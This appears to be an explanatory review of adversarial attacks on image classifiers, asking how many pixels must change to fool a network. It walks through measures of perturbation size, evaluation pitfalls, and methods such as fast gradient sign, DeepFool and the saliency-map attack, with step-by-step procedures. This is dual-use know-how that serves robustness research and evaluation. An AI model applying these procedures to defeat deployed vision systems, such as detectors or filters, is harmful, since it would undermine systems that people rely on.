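# How many pixels must be changed to fool an image classifier

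## What it means to fool a classifier, and how a change is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "frog" or "ship". The classifiers here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called parameters, are set by training on many labelled pictures. A network can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still return a wrong label when someone deliberately makes a small change to a picture. Researchers have studied such changes since 2013 and have wanted to know how small they can be. One way to measure this is to count how many pixels must change before the label does.

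Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, treat the pixel count as a rough test of what happens when a few pixels fail, or when a sticker or dirt covers a small part of the scene. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, quantify a more general reason to search for errors on purpose. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it quickly.

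Published answers range from one pixel to several thousand. Much of that range comes from differences between networks and between pictures, but some of it comes from people counting different things.

### From a picture to a score

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. In a grey picture, each pixel holds one number, its brightness. In a colour picture, each pixel holds three numbers, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue). Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 so that every value runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the maximum). A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels therefore has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values, which the network receives as a list.

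The network uses that list to compute one score, called a logit, for each class. Most networks then apply a function called softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the final numbers are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "ship" become roughly 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The label is the class with the highest number. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the raw scores are enough to determine the label.

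The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For a picture of a cat with the scores above, it is 5 − 3 = 2. If a change to the picture lowers "cat" to 3.9 and raises "dog" to 4.1, the margin falls to −0.2 and the network classifies the picture as "dog". An attack is a procedure that searches for such a change, and it succeeds exactly when the margin drops below zero. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) states the goal in this form. The margin is more useful than the label for guiding the search because it shows progress before the label changes. For example, a change that lowers the margin from 2 to 0.3 leaves the label the same but brings the margin most of the way to zero.

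An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it. The perturbation is the value-by-value difference between the altered picture and the original. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers require the network to label the original correctly, while others require only that the label change. The difference affects pictures the network already gets wrong, because under some conventions they count as fooled by a change of zero pixels.

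An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one, such as "ship". Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest change that causes any error is never larger than the smallest change that causes a particular error. How much larger the targeted change must be depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report three results for each attack, using a random wrong label, the easiest and the hardest.

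Attackers also differ in how much of the network they can see. With white-box access, they have the network's parameters and can compute the gradient, which gives how fast the margin would rise or fall if each input value changed slightly. With black-box access, they can only send in pictures and read the outputs, which are sometimes all the scores and sometimes just the winning label, and the number of queries is often limited. The smallest change that fools the network is the same in both cases, but it is easier to find with white-box access.

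### The smallest change that alters the label

Write x for the original picture and δ for the perturbation, so that the altered picture is x + δ. The minimum-perturbation problem is then:

*Find the δ of smallest size such that the classifier gives x + δ a wrong label and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.*

A targeted attack must produce the chosen label, not just any wrong label. The condition on the values limits the change in each of a pixel's three values to 1. Without it, an attacker could set one pixel to a thousand times the brightness of white, which no picture can contain, and outweigh the rest of the input.

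Strictly, the altered values should also be among the 256 levels that an image file can store. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the search and round the values afterwards. Rounding sometimes makes a very faint perturbation fail, so they then adjust individual values slightly until the attack works again, which it always did in their experiments. Rounding rarely matters for attacks on a handful of pixels, since those pixels usually change by a lot.

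Trying every possible change is impractical. A picture of 1,024 pixels contains about 9 trillion different sets of five pixels, and for each set the attacker still has to choose the colours. Carlini and colleagues note that brute force would work in theory but usually requires too much computation. People therefore test only some of the possible changes, and the numbers they report depend partly on how well they search.

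### Four ways to measure a change

The problem above does not define the size of a change. Researchers use four measures, written with the letter ℓ and an index, and they give very different results. For example, we could alter a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels by shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, or by turning a single black pixel white.

| Measure | What it records | All values moved by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
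|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, the pixel count | How many pixels differ | 1,024 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | The sum of all changes, ignoring sign | 96.4 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any single value | 0.03 | 1 |

The ℓ2 size is ordinary straight-line distance. It is √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 for the faint shift and √3 ≈ 1.73 for the white pixel, so the two changes are practically equal by this measure. The faint shift is about a thousand times larger by pixel count and 32 times larger by ℓ1, but 32 times smaller by ℓ∞. Calling a perturbation "small" is therefore meaningless without naming the measure, and none of the four tracks human perception very well.

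Doubling a perturbation doubles its ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size but doesn't affect its ℓ0 size, which is the number of pixels changed. For this reason, *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) calls ℓ0 a pseudo-norm. The pixel count also jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one pixel changes, however slightly, which makes it awkward for methods that work by small steps.

Evaluators commonly test a network by fixing a budget, the largest perturbation they allow, and counting how many pictures it still classifies correctly under attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the usual budgets for 32-by-32 colour pictures as 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. Changing one pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 size of 1.73 and an ℓ∞ size of 1, far outside the last two budgets. A network could therefore withstand every perturbation within both of those budgets and still be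 fooled by that one-pixel change.

The ℓ1 budget allows the white pixel, but ℓ1 is a poor substitute for the pixel count. A budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white, or to move 3,060 of the 3,072 values by one step out of 255, which changes nearly every pixel. Zhong and Liu (2024) also object in *Sparse-PGD* that attacks with an ℓ1 budget can and do return perturbations spread over many pixels, so anyone who wants few pixels changed has to limit the count itself.

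### Pixels, colour values and image sizes

"How many pixels" is ambiguous for colour images, because changing all three colour values of one pixel could count as one change or three. Croce and Hein count a pixel once if any of its colour values differs. Carlini and Wagner do the same, arguing that it isn't meaningful to consider an attacker who can alter one colour of a pixel but not the others. From here on, "pixel count" is used in this sense.

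Some researchers count changed colour values instead of changed pixels. Papernot and colleagues did so for an early attack, and Carlini and Wagner used both counts when comparing their own attack with it, to be fair. In *σ-zero*, Cinà and colleagues let every attack alter each colour value independently, so their budget is out of 3,072 values rather than 1,024 pixels. Results can be converted only roughly from one count to the other. Let p be the fewest pixels that suffice to fool the classifier on some picture, and v the fewest colour values. Changing v values touches at most v pixels, so p ≤ v, and changing p pixels alters at most 3p values, so v ≤ 3p. A perturbation of 24 colour values may therefore change anywhere from 8 to 24 pixels.

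The size of the picture matters too. Almost all the experiments use one of three collections, which Cinà and colleagues describe as the most popular for this kind of testing. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, including cats, frogs and ships. ImageNet contains photographs of many sizes in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually scale and crop them to 224 by 224 pixels before feeding them to the network.

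| Collection | Pixels | Values | 20 pixels as a share | 1% of the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (28 × 28, grey) | 784 | 784 | 2.6% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32, colour) | 1,024 | 3,072 | 2.0% | 10 |
| ImageNet crop (224 × 224, colour) | 50,176 | 150,528 | 0.04% | 502 |

Counting changed pixels therefore makes attacks on small pictures look more efficient than attacks on large ones, while using a percentage does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner's attack had to change about ten times as many pixels on ImageNet as on MNIST, which makes the ImageNet network look harder to fool. But the ImageNet pictures, at 299 by 299 (89,401 pixels), had 114 times as many pixels as the MNIST ones, so the share that had to change was much lower.

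Neither the pixel count nor the percentage is the right measure in every case. If a CIFAR-10 picture is enlarged sevenfold in each direction, it becomes 224 pixels wide, and each original pixel becomes a block of 49. A one-pixel change is then a 49-pixel change, although the picture looks the same and the share of pixels changed is still 0.1%. This favors using percentages when only the resolution differs. But different collections also have different subjects, numbers of classes and networks, and no conversion can correct for those differences. The safest comparisons are therefore between attacks on the same network and the same pictures.

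### What an attack proves, and what it leaves open

Suppose an attack finds a seven-pixel change that makes a network misclassify a certain picture. Anyone can confirm that seven pixels are enough for that picture by running the altered version through the network. Six might also be enough, because the attack may have missed a better choice among trillions. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the minimum number of pixels. A failed attack gives no bound, because it may have missed a change that works.

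A lower bound on the minimum requires a proof, called a certificate. For example, a certificate for two pixels proves that changing any two pixels to any colours leaves the label the same. If an attack on the same picture succeeds by changing seven pixels, the true minimum is between three and seven. Carlini and Wagner describe the same two approaches and add that proofs are much harder than attacks, which is why most of the numbers in this field come from attacks.

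When a new attack fools an old network with half as many pixels as before, the earlier figure was too high; the network has not become weaker. Scionis and colleagues complain that a good test result may reflect either a strong network or a weak attack, and that the result alone does not show which.

A partial remedy is to run several attacks and keep the smallest result for each picture. Suppose one attack needs 4 pixels on one picture and 10 on another, while a second attack needs 9 and 5. Each attack averages 7, but the smaller numbers, 4 and 5, average 4.5. This is a better estimate because both perturbations exist, though it is still an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues recommended this picture-by-picture reporting in 2019. Scionis and colleagues base their whole method on it and call the combined result the attack frontier.

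### From one picture to a whole test set

Most papers report on hundreds or thousands of pictures, and different ways of summarizing the results can give very different impressions of the same experiment. For example, a test might use ten pictures, one of which the network mislabels before any pixels are changed. An attack might need 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 20 and 42 pixels to fool the network on eight of the others, and fail on the last one.

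The smallest number is 1, so a single pixel can fool this network, but only on one picture. The median over the nine attacked pictures is 8 if the failure counts as infinitely large, the convention of Cinà and colleagues. Including the mislabelled picture at zero lowers the median to 7. The mean over the successes is 12. With a budget of k = 10 pixels, the attack succeeds on five of the nine pictures, a success rate of 56%. Robust accuracy, the share of *all* test pictures that the network labels correctly both before and after the attack, is then 40% (four of ten).

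The mean over successes is the least trustworthy of these measures because it can make a weaker attack look better. If a weaker attack also failed on the two hardest pictures, which needed 20 and 42 pixels, the mean would drop from 12 to 5.7 and the attack would appear twice as good, while the median would stay at 8.

A mean taken only over successful attacks can mislead unless the success rate is reported with it. Carlini and Wagner compared several formulas for guiding an attack on MNIST, averaging the ℓ2 size of the change over successes only. With one formula, the mean was 4.55 for the easiest wrong label, 3.22 for a random one and 2.93 for the hardest, which made the hardest label look the closest. But the success rate fell from 80% to 44% to 18%, so each mean covered fewer and easier cases than the one before. When they applied the same formula to the logits instead of the softmax outputs,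 the attack always succeeded, and the means rose with difficulty, from 1.94 to 3.47 to 6.03. They print the success rate beside every mean.

The summary a paper can give depends partly on the kind of attack it uses. *AttackBench*, a 2024 comparison of attack methods, separates attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation from those that look for an error within a given size. When size is counted in pixels, a minimum-count attack tries to change as few pixels as possible on each picture, while a fixed-budget attack tries to cause an error by changing at most k. A minimum-count attack yields a number for every picture, and Carlini and colleagues point out that sorting those numbers gives the accuracy at every budget. In the example above, accuracy is 90% at zero pixels, 80% at one, 40% at ten and 10% at 42 or more. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each k, or search for the smallest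 k that works on each picture.

The full curve is useful because a single budget can be unrepresentative. One network may be more robust than another to five changed pixels but less robust to fifty. When Scionis and colleagues varied the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of their 20 networks moved by at least five places in the robustness ranking.

A budget can also limit the average share of pixels changed across all pictures, instead of the share changed in each one. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, examined attacks that make adversarial examples on one ImageNet network and try them on ten others. An attack called GPG, which changed 11.7% of the pixels on average, succeeded about 21% of the time. PGD0, an attack by Croce and Hein that changed at most 10% of the pixels in every picture, succeeded 12.8% of the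 time. Song and Jung then counted a success only if that picture stayed within the 10% limit. More than 60% of GPG's perturbations exceeded it, and GPG's success rate fell to 8%, below PGD0's unchanged 12.8%.

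## The first attacks: a small change to every pixel

The researchers who first fooled neural networks on purpose wanted a picture that looked unchanged but received a wrong label. They kept the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of the perturbation small but did not limit the number of pixels changed, so it could spread over the whole picture. Their work is still relevant to pixel counts because two of their three methods come from a calculation that is exact for the simplest kind of classifier, and a similar calculation gives the exact number of pixels that must be changed to fool that classifier.

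Gradient attacks on simpler classifiers came slightly earlier. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn 19 black pixels white or shift all 784 pixels by six levels each.

### Searching for the nearest picture with the wrong label

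Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the targeted version of the minimum-perturbation problem, with ℓ2 as the measure of size. Because the label alone gives a search so little guidance, they replaced the condition on it with a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the target label a low probability and approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. Writing t for the target label, their attack looks for the δ that minimises

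*c · ‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.*

The constant c sets the weight of the perturbation's size relative to the loss. If c is very large, the solution barely changes the picture, and the label stays the same. If c is very small, the label changes, but the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. So the attacker solves the problem for one value of c, checks the label, adjusts c and solves it again. Carlini and Wagner describe the aim as finding the c that gives the closest adversarial example, for instance by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain c.

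For each c, the attacker runs box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the function curves, and so how far to move next. "Box-constrained" means that it keeps every value within the valid range. The whole procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single bottom. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the result is only an upper bound on that minimum.

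One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked had two hidden layers of 100 units each. It labelled every MNIST training digit correctly and misread 1.64% of the test digits. The attack reduced its accuracy on the training digits to 0%, with an average distortion of 0.058. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the ℓ2 size of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixels. Each image has 784 pixels, so the average ℓ2 size was 0.058 × 28, or about 1.6. Turning two or three black pixels white gives about the same ℓ2 size, but the experiment doesn't show whether changing so few pixels could have fooled the network.

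Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the size of the adversarial perturbations, made the same network err on only 5% of the digits. The direction of the change evidently mattered much more than its size. On AlexNet, an ImageNet network, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in brightness. The paper shows photographs that the network labels "ostrich" after such changes.

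### One step along the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare among possible pictures, yet scattered so densely that one lies near almost every real picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the input values. If we move every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε times the number of values times the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. With 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 8/255, the score rises by almost 1.

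Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave much like them, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. If so, an attacker can treat the loss as linear near the picture and take the step that would be best for a linear function. This is the fast gradient sign method:

*δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).*

Raising the loss for the correct label pushes the network towards any error, not a particular wrong label. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss once, keeps only its sign for each input value, and moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε unless it reaches the end of the valid range, so the attack usually changes nearly every pixel.

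Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. Networks of this kind misread about 1% of ordinary MNIST digits. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 89.4%, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the full brightness range is visible, but the researchers argued that people can still read the altered digits easily because MNIST pixels are almost all black or white.

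For photographs, the change can be much smaller. Carlini and Wagner's slower attack made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify pictures by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel's values, which moves a value by at most 1/255. This is nearly the opposite of a one-pixel attack, which can change a single pixel by any amount.

Since the attacker chooses ε in advance, a success at 0.25 does not show whether 0.05 would have been enough. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation. A simple improvement is to take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and trimming the total change back to ε. The usual version is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The single-step attack is still used as a baseline. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), for example, runs it on MNIST alongside a 20-step PGD attack.

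### Estimating the distance to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted a fast attack that also came close to the minimum. They started from a linear classifier with two classes, where the pictures with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary. The shortest way to that boundary is straight towards it, at a right angle. For a deep network the boundary is curved, so they pretend that it is flat, step to where it would be, and look again. In full, the attack works like this:

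1. For each wrong class, compute how far its score lies below that of the original class, and how quickly this gap closes as the pixels change (the difference between the gradients of the two scores).
2. Divide the gap by the ℓ2 length of that gradient difference. The result estimates the distance to the boundary with that class.
3. Pick the class with the nearest estimated boundary and move straight to it. If g is the gap and v the gradient difference, the step is *(g / ‖v‖₂²) · v*.
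4. If the label has not changed, start again from the new picture.

The steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to cross it. Their attack usually needed fewer than three rounds. They acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that works, because each round takes the step that looks best at that moment.

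They compared the three attacks on a CIFAR-10 network called Network in Network, which misclassified 11.5% of the test pictures. They divided the ℓ2 size of each perturbation by the ℓ2 size of the picture and averaged the results.

| Attack | Perturbation relative to picture (ℓ2) | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 2.4% | over 50 seconds |
| Fast gradient sign | 12% | 0.18 seconds |
| DeepFool | 2.3% | 1.1 seconds |

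The comparison with L-BFGS is more informative than the one with fast gradient sign. DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS and took a small fraction of the time to compute. Its fivefold advantage over fast gradient sign is partly an artefact, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all pictures, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so many pictures received a larger change than they needed. The table also gives sizes in ℓ2, although fast gradient sign was designed for ℓ∞. When they measured both attacks in ℓ∞, using a version of DeepFool adapted to it, the advantage shrank to a factor of three.

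A poor estimate of the minimum can also lead to a wrong conclusion about a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the same network further on fast-gradient-sign examples and tracked its robustness with both fast gradient sign and DeepFool. The fast-gradient-sign estimates overstated the benefit of this training and did not show the loss of robustness that DeepFool measured after the first pass through the data.

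### The exact minimum for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, an attacker can calculate the smallest perturbation without a search. The margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so a perturbation δ changes it by w · δ, the sum of each weight times the change in its pixel. If the margin starts at m, the attacker needs the smallest δ that lowers it by m, which brings the picture exactly to the boundary. Any further reduction causes an error.

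Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, no value may change by more than ε. The attacker lowers the margin most by moving every value by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The margin then falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Setting this drop equal to the margin m gives a minimum ε of *m/‖w‖₁*. This perturbation is a fast-gradient-sign step, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues call their method exact for a linear classifier with two classes.

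For ℓ2, a perturbation of a given length lowers the margin most when it points directly against w, and it then lowers the margin by its length times ‖w‖₂. The smallest perturbation that brings the margin to zero therefore has length *m/‖w‖₂*, which is the step DeepFool takes. With more than two classes, w is the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of one wrong class, so the attacker repeats the calculation for each wrong class and keeps the smallest result. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives these formulas in general form, with fast algorithms for the case where a formula would push some values outside the valid range.

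The pixel count depends on that range from the start, because the range limits how far each pixel can lower the margin. A grey pixel with a positive weight lowers the margin most when it turns black, and one with a negative weight when it turns white. Its greatest effect is therefore the size of its weight times the distance from its current value to that end of the range. For a colour pixel, we add up the greatest effects of its three values. We then sort the pixels by their greatest effect and take them from the top until the total reaches m. No other choice of the same number of pixels can lower the margin further, so the count is exact. An attacker can thus find the best of trillions of possible sets of pixels by sorting 1,024 numbers.

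Hein and Andriushchenko use a very similar procedure for ℓ1, but they sort by weight alone. The difference matters when some pixels can change only a little. A pixel with weight 3 that can change by only 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.3, while a pixel with weight 1 that can go all the way from white to black lowers it by 1. The first pixel lowers the margin more per unit of change, so an attacker minimizing the ℓ1 norm changes it first. An attacker minimizing the number of changed pixels starts with the second, because it lowers the margin more in total.

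### A worked example

Suppose a grey picture has 1,024 pixels, all at 0.5, and a linear classifier whose weights are all either 0.01 or −0.01 gives it a margin of 1. The absolute weights add up to 10.24, so the ℓ∞ minimum is 1/10.24, or about 0.098, which is a shift of 25 grey levels in every pixel. If the shifts had random signs instead, most of their effects would cancel, and the margin would typically move by only about 0.03. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same weakness of random noise on MNIST.

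An attacker who wants to change few pixels can move each one by at most 0.5, all the way to black or white. Each move lowers the margin by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so changing 200 pixels brings it to zero. Changing 201, about a fifth of the picture, makes the classifier err.

If we raise a single weight to 2.5 and adjust the constant to keep the margin at 1, turning that one pixel black lowers the margin by 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is enough to change the label. The absolute values of the weights now add up to 12.73, so the ℓ∞ minimum falls only to 1/12.73, or about 0.079.

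| Weights | ℓ∞ minimum | ℓ2 minimum | Pixels needed to reach zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ±0.01 | 0.098 | 3.13 | 200 |
| One raised to 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.40 | 1 |

Shrinking the other 1,023 weights to about 0.0076 removes even the small difference in ℓ∞. The total is 10.24 again and the ℓ∞ minimum returns to 0.098, but changing one pixel is still enough. Two classifiers can therefore be equally robust by the ℓ∞ measure while one needs 200 times as many changed pixels as the other. The number of pixels needed is low when a few pixels carry a large share of the weight.

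In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) measure this concentration with what they call evenness, which is ‖w‖₁ divided by the product of n, the number of weights, and the largest absolute weight. Evenness is 1 when all the weights have the same nonzero absolute value and 1/n when only one weight is nonzero. In the example above, it falls from 1 to 0.005.

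They also tested whether even weights help in practice. One of their tasks was spam filtering with 200 features, each recording whether a certain word appears in an email, so the size of an attack was the number of words changed. They trained several linear classifiers that differed in how the training penalised large weights. The one that penalised only the largest weight, and so tended to even the weights out, lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more words. In a small test on handwritten digits, the same classifier held up better than a standard one against an attack with a limited ℓ1 size, which tends to make a few large changes, but worse against one with a limited ℓ2 size, which tends to make many small ones.

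Biggio and colleagues had seen the effect of a dominant weight when they attacked detectors of malicious PDF files by only adding keywords. Against a linear detector, their gradient attack added the keyword with the most useful weight until its count reached the allowed maximum, then moved to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection.

### Why the ranking is not exact for a deep network

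In a deep network, the gradient of the margin takes the place of the weights. But the gradient describes only very small changes, and it differs for every picture. After the attacker changes one pixel, the other pixels may have more or less influence than before, so the original ranking may be wrong.

Ranking pixels by gradient can miss pixels that matter only when changed together. Many networks use units that compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose one such unit adds the brightness of two black pixels and subtracts 1.5, and the network subtracts four times the unit's output from the margin. With both pixels black, the sum is −1.5 and the output is zero. The gradient for each pixel is also zero, so the ranking puts both last. Turning only one pixel white leaves the sum below zero, but turning both white gives an output of 0.5 and lowers the margin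 by 2. An attacker who relied on the ranking would never choose this pair, even if changing it were the smallest change that would fool the network. The ranking can also place a pixel too high, because a pixel with a steep gradient may stop having any effect after a slight change.

Such errors matter more when counting how many pixels must change than they do for the early attacks. A shift of 1/255 may leave the gradient nearly unchanged, but an attacker who can change only a few pixels usually changes each one by a large amount.

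A network built from units of this kind is exactly linear only within regions of picture space where the same units are active, and even a small change can move a picture into a different region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight lines from ordinary pictures to their fast-gradient-sign versions and found that the two ends lay in different regions. The network was also less linear along these lines than along lines in random directions. This contradicts a strict reading of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which the network is linear all the way. Their attack can still work as long as the loss keeps rising along the line, even if the slope varies.

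*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) explains that one can efficiently find the smallest ℓ2 perturbation within each region, and that the smallest of these over all regions is the true minimum. However, a network has far too many regions to check them all.

Hein and Andriushchenko use the largest gradient difference between two classes anywhere within some distance of the picture, rather than the gradient at the picture itself. Dividing the score gap by this larger number gives a distance within which the label cannot change, as long as it does not exceed the distance they searched. The formula again gives the exact minimum for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere, but for a deep network it gives only a lower bound, which may be far below the true minimum. It covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not the pixel count.

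Attackers who want to change few pixels usually recompute the gradient as the picture changes, as DeepFool does. The saliency attack of Papernot and colleagues does this while choosing pixels, and the later SparseFool attack builds directly on DeepFool.

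## Choosing pixels by gradient: from about a hundred to about a dozen

An attacker who wants to change only a few pixels must first decide which ones. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016, first posted in November 2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues chose them by computing how each pixel affects the score of each class. Their method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), tries to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label. It changes the selected pixels as much as possible and leaves most of the picture alone. Papernot and colleagues expected this approach to be especially useful outside images, for instance against malware detectors, because a program is harder to alter than a picture.

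JSMA requires white-box access. An attacker without that access can look for influential pixels by local search, as in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016).

### How the saliency attack works

For every pixel and every class, the attacker computes how fast that class's score would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and ten possible labels, so this gives a table of 7,840 numbers, called a Jacobian. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative because they compute it layer by layer from the input to the output. The fast gradient sign method uses only one number per pixel, the slope of the loss, which does not show how each class responds separately.

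Papernot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When either input is close to 0, the derivative is small, and a change of that size barely affects the output. An attacker can therefore use the derivatives to find where a change is likely to have a large effect.

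The next step is to turn the table into one score per pixel, called its saliency. For a target class t, let α be the rate at which the target's score rises as the pixel gets brighter, and let β be the sum of the same rates for all the other classes. Then:

*saliency = α · |β| if α > 0 and β < 0, and 0 otherwise.*

A pixel with high saliency helps the target and hurts the other classes taken together.

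Very few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so the attack scores them in pairs, adding the two α values and the two β values. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1 and fails because it slightly helps the other classes. Another has α = −0.5 and β = −6 and fails because it slightly hurts the target. Their sums, α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, meet both conditions and give a saliency of about 26.6. Pixels in groups of three or more could compensate for each other in the same way, but an MNIST image already has 306,936 pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

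The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current picture.
2. Find the pair of available pixels with the highest saliency.
3. Set both pixels to 1, which is full white, and remove them from the list of available pixels.
4. Stop if the network now returns the target label, if no pixels are left, or if the attack has used up its rounds. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The attacker sets the maximum number of rounds through Υ, the largest percentage of pixels that may change:

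*max_iter = ⌊784 · Υ / 200⌋.*

The attack may change at most 784 · Υ / 100 pixels. Each round changes two pixels, so the maximum number of rounds is half that number, rounded down.

Papernot and colleagues also tried raising pixels by less than the full amount, but the attack then had to change more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018) measured this trade-off with a variant of JSMA in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*. When they used steps of 0.1 and changed no pixel by more than 0.5, the average number of changed pixels on MNIST rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the ℓ2 size of the change fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

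The pairing only matters because Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives of the logits rather than the softmax probabilities. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose, and β always equals −α. The two conditions would then become one, and the best pair would be the two pixels with the highest α. Logits have no fixed total, so a pixel can raise all of them at once. Papernot and colleagues preferred logits anyway because softmax can produce extreme derivatives that make the saliency scores less accurate.

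### Results on handwritten digits

The main experiment used a network that labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Papernot and colleagues took 30,000 digits and tried to make the network give each one all nine wrong labels in turn, for a total of 270,000 attacks. Of these attacks, 97.10% succeeded, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. With the failures included, the average rises to 4.44%, or about 35 pixels. Each attack took less than a second.

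Papernot and colleagues also ran 9,000 attacks that turned pixels black instead of white. The success rate dropped to 64.7%, and the successful attacks changed an average of 3.62% of the pixels, or 28 pixels. This average doesn't show that darkening needs fewer pixels, because it leaves out the more than a third of attacks that failed, which were probably the harder ones. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing white pixels takes away information that the network needs to recognise any digit. The result also depends on the task. Wiyatno and Xu set no limit on the number of rounds and counted only the easiest wrong label for each digit. Under those conditions, darkening always worked on MNIST and took 16.9 pixels on average, against 17.9 for brightening.

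In a preliminary test of adversarial training, Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training set and trained a new network on it. JSMA's success rate fell by 7.2%, and the average number of pixels it changed rose by 37.5%. The test used the same attack for training and evaluation, so the network might have resisted a different attack less.

### Easy digits, hard digits and what people could read

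Papernot and colleagues found that the digits 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. It was easy to turn other digits into 0, 8 or 9, but very hard to turn them into 1 or 7. Pairs of original and target digits with low success rates also tended to need more pixel changes when the attack did work.

An average over successful attacks depends on the success rate, so Papernot and colleagues ran the attack with nine limits on the share of pixels it could change, from 0.3% to 38.3% (2 to 300 pixels by their formula). For each pair of starting digit and target, they plotted the average share of pixels changed against the success rate and used the area under the curve to measure how hard the pair was. The results showed a pattern similar to the simple averages.

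They then looked for a way to predict hardness without running the attack. In the first round, they measured how much of the saliency map was zero, since more zeros leave the attacker fewer useful moves. They judged this "adversarial distance" accurate enough to predict which combinations would be hard.

The network's probabilities during the attacks show that the hard combinations of starting and target digit needed more changes to leave the original class. After that, reaching the target took a similar number of changes in every case. The paper connects this with the network's greater confidence in some digits, which explains the differences between starting digits better than it explains why 1 is such a hard target. Another likely reason for that is that the attack could only add white pixels, and a 1 has fewer of them than most digits, so it is difficult to make an 8, for example, look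 like a 1.

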